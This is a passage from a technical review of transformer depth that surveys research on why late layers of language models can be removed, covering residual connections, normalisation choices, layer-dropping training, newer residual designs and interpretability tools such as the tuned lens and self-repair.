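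h₂ = x + F₁x + F₂x + F₂F₁x

With L layers, there are 2ᴸ paths, and deleting any one layer removes half of them. A network without residual connections has a single path, which any deletion breaks. Veit and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. Deleting any layer of VGG, a 15-layer network without residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, no single deletion had a noticeable effect except at the few blocks that change the size of the representation. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks. With ten missing, it was about 20%, although only about one path in a thousand remained. (The paper gives one in a million, but 2¹⁰ is 1,024.)

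More than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 of the 54 blocks. The gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the path's length, so most of the training signal comes from shorter paths. Veit and colleagues conclude that the network behaves like a collection of fairly shallow networks trained together.

Path counting explains why a model can still work after layers are deleted, but not why late layers are safer to delete. Skipping three middle layers of RoBERTa removes seven-eighths of its paths, as does skipping the last three, but skipping the middle layers harms performance on MNLI far more. Path counts also can't distinguish RoBERTa from ELECTRA, which has the same number of paths. To predict which layers matter, one would have to know how much each path contributes, which depends on what the model learned. Real layers are also nonlinear, so the paths are not separate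 and their contributions can't simply be added up.

### Layers that refine an earlier estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, noted that viewing a residual network as many shallow networks doesn't explain how a layer can work with an input so different from the one it was trained on. They proposed that consecutive layers estimate the same features, with the first giving a rough estimate and later ones improving it without changing what each number stands for. Removing a layer would then give the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same features.

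They made this precise by requiring that the average difference between each layer's estimate and the feature's final value be zero, so the average update must also be zero. In a 50-layer image network, the average error was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block within each stage. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence of refinement if the stage's last output is used as the final value. This is because the distance to the last vector also shrinks with every layer in the toy model of perpendicular updates, even though no layer in that model refines anything.

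Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, explained how training could produce refinement. If a layer's update F is small, its effect on the loss is approximately

loss(h + F) ≈ loss(h) + F·g

where g is the gradient of the loss at h, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it favours updates that point against g. Each layer then does something like one step of gradient descent, applied to the representation instead of the weights.

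In the Yelp classifier, the direction that lowers the loss on a positive review is d, the head's "positive" row minus its "negative" row. A refining layer therefore increases the margin, as four late layers do when they raise it from 3 to 8.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the idea on four convolutional image classifiers. In every block, the updates on average pointed against the gradient, most strongly in the later blocks. In two of the networks, the first few blocks made large updates, up to twice the length of their input, and deleting them severely damaged performance. Later blocks made small updates, and deleting one usually had little effect.

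They also applied the final classifier after each of the last five blocks to see which images the blocks affected. Many of the corrected images were borderline, meaning that a change of less than 10% in probability would change the label. Late refinement can therefore barely change average accuracy and still determine the labels of borderline images. Not all of this refinement helps, since loss on the test images rose after the last block while loss on the training images kept falling.

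Greff and colleagues expected a network's features to change in kind only where the size of its representation changes. A transformer's vectors stay the same size throughout, so by that rule all its layers should refine one set of features. But the two blocks in fine-tuned RoBERTa suggest that any refinement there probably happens within each block, and that the features change in kind between them.

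### Post-norm encoders

BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA are post-norm models, so normalisation keeps the residual stream from growing across layers. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, proves a bound on the stream's norm that depends only on the learned scales and offsets, not on depth. Norm growth therefore can't explain why RoBERTa's last four layers are removable.

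The toy model behaves differently with post-norm. Suppose normalisation returns the stream to length 1 after every layer, and every update is a third as long as the stream and at right angles to it. Each layer's output then has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its input, so late layers no longer look more redundant than early ones. Late layers also contribute more to the final vector, because each normalisation shrinks what earlier layers added. In a 12-layer model, the last four updates would supply 34% of the final squared length and the first four only 15%.

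Emadi also compares the Jacobians. For two pre-norm layers whose sublayers contribute J₁ and J₂, the combined Jacobian is

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

In a pre-norm model, the first term is the identity, which passes a change in the input through unaltered. In a post-norm model, every term also includes the Jacobians of the normalisation steps, so no term does this. Emadi cautions that this difference is only structural. The other pre-norm terms can cancel the identity, so a change in the input may not reach the output.

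Sun and colleagues predicted that post-norm would reverse the usual pattern and make early layers less useful than late ones. They trained two 130-million-parameter Llama models that differed only in normalisation. In the post-norm model, early layers were similar to one another and easy to remove, while later layers were distinct and mattered more; in the pre-norm model, the late layers were the similar ones. The comparison is clean but limited to one small size, because their post-norm models with 250 million or more parameters failed to train properly.

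They also removed single layers from BERT-large and tested it on SQuAD. Again, the late layers mattered much more than the early ones.

In Phang and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa shows the opposite pattern, with a crucial first layer and late layers that can be removed. The task may account for much of the difference. On SQuAD, the model has to mark where an answer begins and ends, so its head needs a good vector for every token, whereas Phang and colleagues' heads used only the CLS vector. Merchant and colleagues' results also suggest this, since fine-tuning changed more of BERT's layers for SQuAD than for MNLI. Normalisation may still make late layers in encoders harder to remove, but RoBERTa's can be removed anyway.

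A post-norm layer can still be close to the identity. If its update is zero, it only normalises a vector that the previous layer has already normalised. This second normalisation changes nothing when the learned scales are uniform and the offsets are zero, and may change little when they are nearly so. But the layer comes close to the identity in this way only if training makes its update small.

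### The no-op conjecture and ELECTRA

Phang and colleagues conjecture that late layers learn a no-op or make only slight adjustments once the task is solved. Residual connections make a no-op easy to achieve because they add a layer's output to its input, so the layer can pass its input on unchanged by outputting zeros. Without residual connections, it would have to learn to copy all 768 numbers.

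Once earlier layers make the correct answer clear, fine-tuning changes the late layers very little. In a two-label classifier, the gradient from each example is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong label. This probability is 4.7% at a logit margin of 3 and 0.03% at a margin of 8. If the first eight layers already produce a margin of 8, training on that example barely changes the remaining four.

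A weak gradient doesn't by itself make a late layer close to the identity. Before fine-tuning, the late layers helped predict masked words, and weights that receive no gradient don't change. Something must therefore keep the updates these layers add to the residual stream from disturbing the new answer. Fine-tuning may shrink these updates or change their direction so that they no longer affect the task head. Or the late layers may happen to respond weakly to the new kind of CLS vector, which is plausible because the late CLS vectors in fine-tuned models don't resemble any vectors in the pretrained models.

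ALBERT's layers share weights, so a late layer can't learn a different function from an early one. If the late updates are close to zero, the CLS vector must have settled at a point where the shared function adds almost nothing. This is close to what Greff and colleagues describe. Normalisation probably helps, because Jastrzębski and colleagues found that naively sharing weights between the blocks of an image network made its representations explode in size.

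Phang and colleagues measured CKA and task scores, which can't distinguish a layer that does nothing from one that changes its input without changing the prediction. The table compares three possibilities for layers 9 to 12 of the Yelp classifier.

| What the late layers do to the CLS vector | Size of the updates | Margin | CKA across the layers | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add almost nothing | Near zero | Unchanged | Near 1 | Unchanged |
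| Refine the answer | Small, along d | Grows | High | Slightly lower |
| Add the same vector to every review, at right angles to d | Possibly large | Unchanged | 1 | Unchanged |

Measuring the updates and the margins would distinguish the two explanations. The small drop on Yelp fits refinement slightly better than a strict no-op, because removing layers that do nothing would leave every label unchanged. Khan and Tiwari's result for Laya also fits refinement better, since the last six layers strongly affected the model's confidence but hardly any of its decisions.

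ELECTRA has every architectural feature of RoBERTa that could make a late layer close to the identity, but only RoBERTa's late layers can be removed. Residual connections therefore allow near-identity layers but don't guarantee them, and training determines whether they appear. VGG has no residual connections, and its performance collapses when any layer is deleted, which suggests that the connections are close to necessary.

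Phang and colleagues fine-tuned the two models with the same settings on the same tasks, so the difference must come from the pretrained weights. The no-op conjecture applies only when an earlier layer has solved the task. Refitting the head did not make up for the loss of ELECTRA's last layers, so those layers were evidently still contributing to the solution, and the ELECTRA result doesn't refute the conjecture.

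## Training experiments that change how much late layers matter

Controlled training experiments show that changing a model's residual connections or how it is trained changes how much it depends on its late layers. This is what we would expect if residual connections and training make those layers removable. The experiments also show that a model can benefit from extra layers and still work when almost any one of them is removed.

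### Dropping layers while BERT trains

Zhang and He (2020), in *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping*, pretrained post-norm and pre-norm 12-layer BERT models, randomly skipping half of the layers on average at each step. Skipping layers made the post-norm model perform much worse, and its training diverged at a higher learning rate. The pre-norm model's final loss was only slightly higher than without skipping.

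Zhang and He attribute the difference to how much each layer changed its input. As training went on, the upper layers of the pre-norm model came to change their inputs very little, while those of the post-norm model kept changing theirs a lot. Removing an upper layer from a pre-norm model therefore barely changes the input to the next layer.

This experiment tests whether training works with missing layers, not whether a finished model does. RoBERTa, a post-norm model, can still lose its last four layers after fine-tuning. Post-norm training is also generally unstable. Zhang and He's post-norm BERT diverged at the higher learning rate even without layer dropping, so this instability may explain some of the difference.

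They then turned layer dropping into a way to speed up pre-norm training. In simplified form, the rule for each layer is

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + (G/p) Fₗ(LN(xₗ))

where G is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p keeps the average update the same size. Training starts with every layer present, then drops layers more and more often, especially late ones. For most of training, the last layer is missing about half the time, and all twelve layers run together in fewer than one step in 25. Fine-tuning uses the full model.

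| Pretraining | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Post-norm, 12 layers | 82.1 |
| Pre-norm, 12 layers | 82.6 |
| Pre-norm, 9 layers | 81.8 |
| Pre-norm, 12 layers, random dropping at a fixed rate | 82.7 |
| Pre-norm, 12 layers, progressive dropping | 83.2 |

The nine-layer model took about as much computation to train as the two models with dropping but scored lower than both. Having twelve layers therefore helped, even though only about nine ran at each step on average. However, the gaps are small, and each score summarises five fine-tuning runs, which don't capture the variation between pretraining runs.

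### Teaching a model to survive removal

Zhang and He adapted stochastic depth, a method from image recognition that skips random layers during training and uses all of them afterwards. Fan, Grave and Joulin's LayerDrop (2019) also skips random layers while training transformers, so that users can later shorten a trained model to the depth they want.

Both methods train a model to give good answers with layers missing. If each of twelve layers has a 20% chance of being absent, the complete network runs in only 7% of training steps. Later layers learn to work with inputs that lack some earlier updates, and the model learns not to depend on any single layer for something important. A LayerDrop model therefore tolerates layer removal because it was trained to, which does little to explain why RoBERTa, which was trained without dropping layers, can lose its late layers.

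*Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (Shibata, Yano and colleagues, 2026) lists LayerDrop among methods for reducing redundancy. But LayerDrop also increases redundancy in the sense that it makes layers easier to remove. Both descriptions can be true if each layer does more useful work but also overlaps more with the others.

### Four changes to the residual connection

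Other researchers have changed the rule that combines a layer's output with earlier ones. In the table, F is the function a layer computes.

| Design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pre-norm | xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(LN(xₗ)) |
| LayerNorm Scaling | xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(LN(xₗ)/√l) |
| Keel | xₗ₊₁ = LN(αxₗ + F(LN(xₗ))) |
| Hyper-connections | Xₗ₊₁ = XₗA + F(LN(Xₗa))bᵀ |
| Attention Residuals (AttnRes) | input to layer l = w₀v₀ + w₁v₁ + … + wₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁ |

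**LayerNorm Scaling**, which Sun and colleagues proposed to counter the growth of the residual stream, divides the normalised input of layer l by √l, so layer 25 receives an input a fifth as long as usual. But this also shortens the late layers' updates. In the toy model of perpendicular updates, if an update's length is proportional to its input's, layer 24 adds an update about 11% as long as the stream, compared with 21% in ordinary pre-norm. Any benefit to late layers must therefore come from how the weights adapt during training.

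Measurements of LayerNorm Scaling have been discouraging. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, a model with LayerNorm Scaling reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer than an ordinary model. Srivastava and Kanan found that loss with LayerNorm Scaling got worse as depth increased beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256.

**Keel** (Chen and Wei, January 2026) revives post-norm. They estimate that early in training, the residual path of an ordinary post-norm model weakens the gradient by a factor of √2 at every sublayer, or about 4,000 over the 24 sublayers of a 12-layer model. Keel multiplies the incoming vector by α, the total number of sublayers, before adding the update, so the gradient along this path stays almost constant at any depth.

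Chen and Wei trained two models, one with Keel and one with pre-norm, on a trillion tokens. Each had 3 billion parameters and 256 layers (512 sublayers). The Keel model averaged 62.5 on 14 tests and the pre-norm model 58.7. The pre-norm model was trained at a lower learning rate because it became unstable at the rate used for Keel. In shorter runs with equal learning rates, Keel led by 1.0 to 3.3 points.

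They also removed one layer at a time and measured perplexity. In both designs, the first few layers were essential, and among the rest, removing later layers did more harm than removing earlier ones. Keel mainly increased the harm from removing shallow layers. The ordinary pre-norm models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B also depended more on their deeper layers in this test. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers contribute little in pre-norm models, but it is consistent with Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers matter for the token the model is currently predicting.

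*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced **hyper-connections**, which replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, stored as the columns of a matrix X. Each layer uses the weights a to combine the streams into one input, and the weights b to set how much of its update to add to each stream. The matrix A mixes the streams. With one stream and every weight set to 1, this is the ordinary pre-norm residual connection.

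In **AttnRes**, each layer's input is a weighted sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier sublayers. The layer compares a learned query with a normalised copy of each of these vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. A late output can therefore make up most of the next layer's input, whereas in a pre-norm transformer all the weights are fixed at 1, so it is always one term in a long sum.

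*Attention Residuals* (Chen, 2026) reports that its method made output sizes more even across depth in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. Sebastian Raschka's explainer of the same title describes the method's gains as consistent but modest, with an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in use.

Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory. A variant, Block AttnRes, uses less by summing outputs within blocks of layers and letting later layers select among the block totals. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes each layer's input as a mixture of the embedding, the totals of completed blocks and the current block's partial sum.

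### The same number of parameters at different depths

Results for these methods are hard to compare because they come from experiments with different data and training settings. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs, each with about 400 million parameters, on the same data. They made the deeper models narrower, ranging from 16 layers with vectors of 1,216 numbers to 32 layers with vectors of 896. They also chose the best learning rate for each design.

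| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

At 32 layers, hyper-connections reach about 8% lower perplexity than pre-norm, and AttnRes about 6% lower. Both designs kept improving as layers were added, in tests of up to 70 layers. Pre-norm did better with fewer, wider layers.

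A narrower model needs fewer parameters for its vocabulary, which leaves more for its layers. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a fixed 300 million parameters in the layers alone, and the two designs still improved with depth. The deeper models also used more computation, with 4,096 tokens taking about 3.0 trillion operations to process in the 16-layer models and 4.4 trillion in the 70-layer ones. Extra computation alone can't explain the gains, because pre-norm models got worse as their layers increased from 16 to 32.

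In DepthBench, LayerNorm Scaling and Keel showed no steady benefit from depth. For Keel, the reason may be too little training data. Chen and Wei advise against using it with little data, and most of their tests used 250 billion tokens or more, while the DepthBench models were trained on about 8 billion.

At 1.6 billion parameters, models with full AttnRes still improved with depth, but models with hyper-connections no longer clearly did. Wang and colleagues suggest that hyper-connections need more careful tuning as models grow. The models are all decoders and small by current standards, so the results are only indirect evidence about RoBERTa.

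### Gains from depth without indispensable layers

Wang and colleagues ran two tests on the last three-quarters of each 32-layer model to see whether the deeper models made more use of their late layers. In the first, they skipped a layer and measured how much the updates of later layers changed, as Csordás and colleagues had done. In the second, they swapped pairs of layers and measured the change in loss.

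| Share of layer pairs | Pre-norm | Hyper-connections | Full AttnRes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping one changes the other's update by more than 45% | 1% | 7% | 16% |
| Swapping them changes the loss by more than 15% | 8% | 35% | 46% |

A 15% rise in these models' loss raises their perplexity by about 50%, so the swaps often seriously damaged models with the two new designs. The exact percentages depend on cut-offs that Wang and colleagues chose, so the order of the three designs is more informative.

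Neighbouring layers also looked less alike in both new designs. For AttnRes, this is weaker evidence that the layers do more, because Wang and colleagues compared the mixtures that layers receive. These mixtures can differ simply because the mixing weights change from one layer to the next, even if the layer in between added little.

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, however, removing single layers affected hyper-connections much as it affected pre-norm. Removing the first layer greatly harmed performance, but removing most later layers had little effect. Full AttnRes depended on more of its layers, especially the first and last. So although the model with hyper-connections gained from depth and its late layers affected one another more, it could still answer these questions after losing almost any one of those layers.

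*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss in language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, and attributes this to similar layers averaging out one another's errors. Suppose each of 32 layers makes an independent estimate with the same error variance, and the model averages them. Going from 16 layers to 32 halves the variance of the average, but removing one of the 32 raises it by only about 3%. Adding layers can therefore lower a model's loss even though the model may barely need any single one of them.

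### The versions in released models

Some large models now use modified forms of these designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirms that its models use manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed in *mHC* to make training more stable. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, uses AttnRes. Wang and colleagues followed its settings when they divided their Block AttnRes models into eight blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also describes a model that uses Block AttnRes, with four transformer layers per block.

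In DepthBench, neither modified version kept the steady gain from depth. Block AttnRes reached its lowest loss, 2.715, with 20 layers. With 32 layers, its loss rose to 2.730, still well below pre-norm's 2.782. mHC did best with 24 layers.

Wang and colleagues found a likely cause in each design. In Block AttnRes, which was meant to make better use of depth, layers gave almost no weight to the current block's running sum until the first block was complete. The first eight layers of the 32-layer model therefore took their input mostly from the embedding instead of building on one another's outputs.

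In mHC, the entries of the mixing matrix can't be negative, and each row and column must sum to 1, so repeated mixing makes the streams more alike. With two streams, suppose each layer keeps 90% of a stream and takes 10% from the other. The difference between the streams shrinks by a fifth at every layer, and after ten layers about 11% of the original difference remains. New updates can make the streams differ again, but the earlier contributions are harder to separate in later layers.

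Unconstrained hyper-connections can also leave their extra streams largely unused. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that the streams often mix very little and that one of them carries most of the signal. Giving the streams different starting values reduced this dominance and improved several versions of mHC.

DepthBench did not test DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3 themselves. Both models use these designs, which shows that their developers found the designs worthwhile, but not that the models have few redundant layers.

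### Changing the training but not the architecture

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* keeps an ordinary pre-norm architecture but adds layers during training. The model starts with four layers. At each later stage, the researchers copy four layers from around the middle and insert the copies there, until the model has 24 layers. They try two ways of choosing which layers to copy.

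The two grown models with 1.7 billion parameters had almost the same loss (1.97 and 1.96) as one trained at full depth from the start (1.96), but they scored higher on maths word problems (16.1% and 18.6%, compared with 13.8%).

The researchers then cut each model after each layer in turn and fitted a small map from that layer to the output head. On a synthetic task of tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. Training alone can therefore change how much a model relies on its late layers, even if its loss hardly changes. One possible reason is that the last few layers were added early, when the model had few other layers to share the computation.

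Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, also found that adding layers partway through training made more depth worthwhile. Their gains don't come from growth alone, because they also periodically normalised the residual stream and added an earlier layer's output back into it.

Shibata and colleagues changed the training objective to discourage the large change that decoders usually make in their last layer. This jump grows during ordinary pretraining. To suppress it, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

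Σ wₗ (1 − cos(xₗ, xₗ₊₁))/2

The weights wₗ are largest for the last layers. The penalty has to cover more than the final layer, because penalising only the final layer moved the jump to the layer before it.

The penalty raised the average score on nine tasks from 47.5 to 48.5 in a model with 170 million parameters, from 55.8 to 56.2 in one with 1 billion, and from 60.2 to 60.8 in one with 3.4 billion. In the largest model, the cosine similarity between the last layer's input and output rose from 0.85 to 0.996, while most of the first 26 layers changed their inputs slightly more than without the penalty.

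Shibata and colleagues interpret this as better use of the middle layers. By the same measure, the last four of the 30 layers became more redundant, and the final one became a near-identity layer. A decoder's final layer is usually an exception to late-layer redundancy, but this result shows that a good language model doesn't need that exception. Shibata and colleagues did not remove any layers, so their results don't show whether the model could now work without its last one.

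### Running the middle layers twice

Z.ai's GLM-5.4, announced in November 2026, reuses layers instead of removing them. The first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice with the same weights, and the last 24 run once (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). Z.ai converted an existing model to this design by training it further. At first, the second pass increased the magnitude of the vectors and gave later layers inputs unlike those they had trained on, so Z.ai added learned gates that control how much each pass adds to the vectors.

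Z.ai also trained 30-billion-parameter models with and without the loop. The looped model scored higher on all five tests, with 30.4% against 19.2% on AIME25, a maths competition. It used about 10% more training computation, which may account for some of the gain. The result suggests that middle layers can usefully process their own output, but Z.ai did not test whether the model could work without those layers.

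## What late layers compute, and why removal can understate it

A layer can improve a model's predictions on almost every text and still be removable. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any layer except the first barely raised the perplexity of Pythia 6.9B. They also found that the update from each of the model's 32 layers pointed towards lower loss at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with cosine similarities no larger than 0.05, but far stronger than chance would produce in vectors with 8 million entries.

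Deleting late layers can understate what they contribute, so researchers also decode the residual stream after each layer and study individual neurons and attention heads.

### Decoding an intermediate layer into a prediction

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a decoder's output head to an intermediate vector:

LogitLens(hₗ) = LN(hₗ)W

Here hₗ is a token's vector after layer l, LN is the model's final normalisation, and W is the matrix that turns a vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The result is the prediction the model would make if the layers after l were removed. Computing it at every layer shows how the prediction develops.

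In GPT-2, the decoded predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. The lens works badly on some other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers is often the token the model has just received, not a plausible next token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens gives some vocabulary entries far too much probability at almost every depth. The vectors in these models may still contain the right information, but in a form the output head can't use, as with the rotated layer in the CKA example.

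Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a small map for each layer, which they call the tuned lens:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ converts the vector into the coordinates the head uses, and bₗ stands in for the average of the missing updates. The lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the correct next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model itself doesn't use.

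The tuned lens's predictions converge smoothly on the model's final output, and their perplexity falls from layer to layer. To test whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, Belrose and colleagues erased individual directions from the vectors at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The directions whose erasure most changed the lens's output also tended to be those that most changed the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

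A text's prediction depth is the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. Once Pythia 12B has processed "It was the best of times", its predictions for the rest of the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* become very confident in the early layers, probably because it has memorised the passage. Across eleven tasks, questions the model learned later in training tended to have a greater prediction depth, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. Layers beyond the prediction depth don't change the top answer, but they can still change its probability.

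Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces another refinement, the Jacobian lens. It replaces all the remaining layers with a matrix Jₗ, which gives the average response of the final vectors, at the current token and later ones, to a small change in hₗ:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jₗhₗ))

In one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. In the middle layers, the highest-ranked words included "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway". In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaced them. So the final layers seem to turn a more abstract state into a particular token. A fine-tuned sentiment classifier never has to produce a token, which may be one reason its late layers have less left to compute.

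Csordás and colleagues found that late layers mainly affect the prediction at the current token. Consistent with this, Elie reports in *J-space, open models* that a small change in the deepest layers affects the next position's prediction only 3–6% as much as the current position's. Elie's result is weak evidence, since an AI agent designed and ran much of the work with little supervision.

### Proposing tokens and suppressing them

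Lad and colleagues propose that decoders work in four overlapping stages. The early layers combine word fragments into words and names, and the next layers build features of meaning. In the third stage, prediction ensembling, many neurons jointly turn those features into candidate next tokens. In the fourth, residual sharpening, the last layers suppress features and tokens that no longer fit.

The first evidence for ensembling is that models represent word meaning before their predictions settle. Simple classifiers can best tell whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences when they use vectors from the middle layers, but the logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions there. From about the midpoint, the uncertainty falls steadily and the decoded prediction approaches the final one.

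Prediction neurons also appear around the midpoint. These are MLP neurons whose output strongly raises the scores of a few tokens. They are most common about 85% of the way through the stack. The decoded predictions approach the final output fastest in the layers where the number of prediction neurons is rising.

To test whether such neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers on neuron activations in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons outperformed those that used one, and sometimes outperformed the model's own top prediction. This fits an ensemble but isn't strong evidence for one, because a trained classifier usually improves with more inputs. The classifiers also only had to make a yes/no prediction, while the model has to rank its whole vocabulary.

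In the last layers, suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The norm of MLP outputs also grows towards the end in all 16 models that Lad and colleagues measured. When they ran a block of five layers from the second half twice, the final predictions became more certain. Repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved scores on standard tests, which is better evidence of useful sharpening because a more certain prediction isn't necessarily more accurate.

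Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. If the stages are roughly right, they explain why deletion experiments can remove one late layer without much damage, since other late layers promote the same tokens. They also explain why a model that loses a sharpening layer can still rank the right answer first but give it a worse probability.

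### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

Some neurons in a decoder's last layer strongly affect the model's confidence but hardly affect its top prediction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how these "entropy neurons" work and found them in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B.

GPT-2 Small's output matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any score. Entropy neurons add long vectors in those directions. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and shrinks all the scores together.

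Suppose the stream has length 100 and the leading token scores 4 higher than the only other candidate. A neuron that adds a vector of length 75 in an unused direction raises the stream's length to 125, which shrinks the gap to 3.2. The leading token's probability falls from 98.2% to 96.1%, but it still ranks first.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by setting each neuron's activation to its average, once letting the normalisation scale change in response and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale greatly reduced the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

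One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confident and wrong. The model becomes very confident on text that repeats an earlier passage. On such text, keeping this neuron from rising above its average activation lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Removing the neuron would barely change the model's accuracy. Khan and Tiwari's encoder showed a similar pattern on a larger scale when it lost its last six layers.

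The last layers can make a model's confidence better calibrated in English but worse calibrated in other languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested decoders from eight model families on multiple-choice questions in English and other languages. They kept the final layer's answer and measured the probability each earlier layer assigned to it. In English, calibration improved through the last layer. In most other languages, it was best in the late-middle layers, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. Llama 3's final calibration error was 4.6 points in English and averaged 23.1 points in the other languages.

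Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mostly on English adapts the last layer to English output. This is plausible, though they didn't vary the training data to test it. Their result also doesn't mean that the model would answer better without its last layers, because every answer came from the final layer.

### Late layers that copy mistakes

Late layers can lower accuracy when a prompt contains errors. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave decoders a series of labelled examples followed by a new text to classify. The labels were either all correct or consistently swapped, for example with every vegetable labelled "sport". They removed the output of all layers after layer 16 in GPT-J, or of only the attention or MLP sublayers in those layers. The table shows average accuracy on 14 datasets, adjusted for the model's bias towards particular labels.

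| Removed after layer 16 | Correct labels in the prompt | Swapped labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Whole layers | 64.0% | 47.7% |
| Attention sublayers | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| MLP sublayers | 65.8% | 38.0% |

The late layers look redundant when the labels are correct, since removing them lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, about one standard error. But keeping them lowers accuracy by ten points when the labels are swapped. This effect was much smaller in the two other models for which Halawi and colleagues report these figures, at 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX.

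In GPT-J, nearly all the harm comes from attention. Halawi and colleagues found late attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of all heads in the model, closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels, and had almost no effect on the correctly labeled prompts.

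Kaya and colleagues' term "overthinking" fits these results if the swapped labels are mistakes. But if the prompt is meant to make the model call vegetables "sport", the late layers are following the examples correctly and the shortened model is not. Either way, the late layers do something that tests with correct labels would not detect.

### How other layers hide a deletion

Deleting a layer can also understate its contribution because later layers respond to its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a decoder with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared two quantities for each attention and MLP sublayer:

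- **Direct effect:** how much the sublayer's own output adds to the score of the top token, with everything else held fixed.
- **Total effect:** how much that score changes when the sublayer's output is swapped for one from another prompt and later layers are free to respond.

In most cases, the total effect of removing a sublayer was smaller than its direct effect, even though the removal could also damage later layers that depend on it. A later attention sublayer often added more than usual to the top token's score, and late MLPs, which normally push that score down, pushed it down less. For attention sublayers in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a sublayer that directly adds 2 to a score would lower the score by only about 0.6.

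McGrath and colleagues describe two simple circuits in which removing a component does not change the output. In the first, a later component always subtracts whatever the earlier one adds, so the earlier component never affects the output. In the second, the later component does nothing while the earlier one is working but supplies the same value when the earlier one is removed. The measured effect of deletion is zero in both circuits, although the earlier component does useful work only in the second.

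The compensation can't come from training with missing layers, because this model was trained without dropout or layer skipping. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect, which they call self-repair, in several other model families and on ordinary text, even when they replaced the output of just one attention head. If replacing a head's output removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the correct token's score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

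Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to the final normalisation. Removing an output that points along the residual stream reduces the stream's magnitude, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. Their rough estimate is that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair.

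Another part comes from a few neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when the head is missing. In one test on Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differed between prompts.

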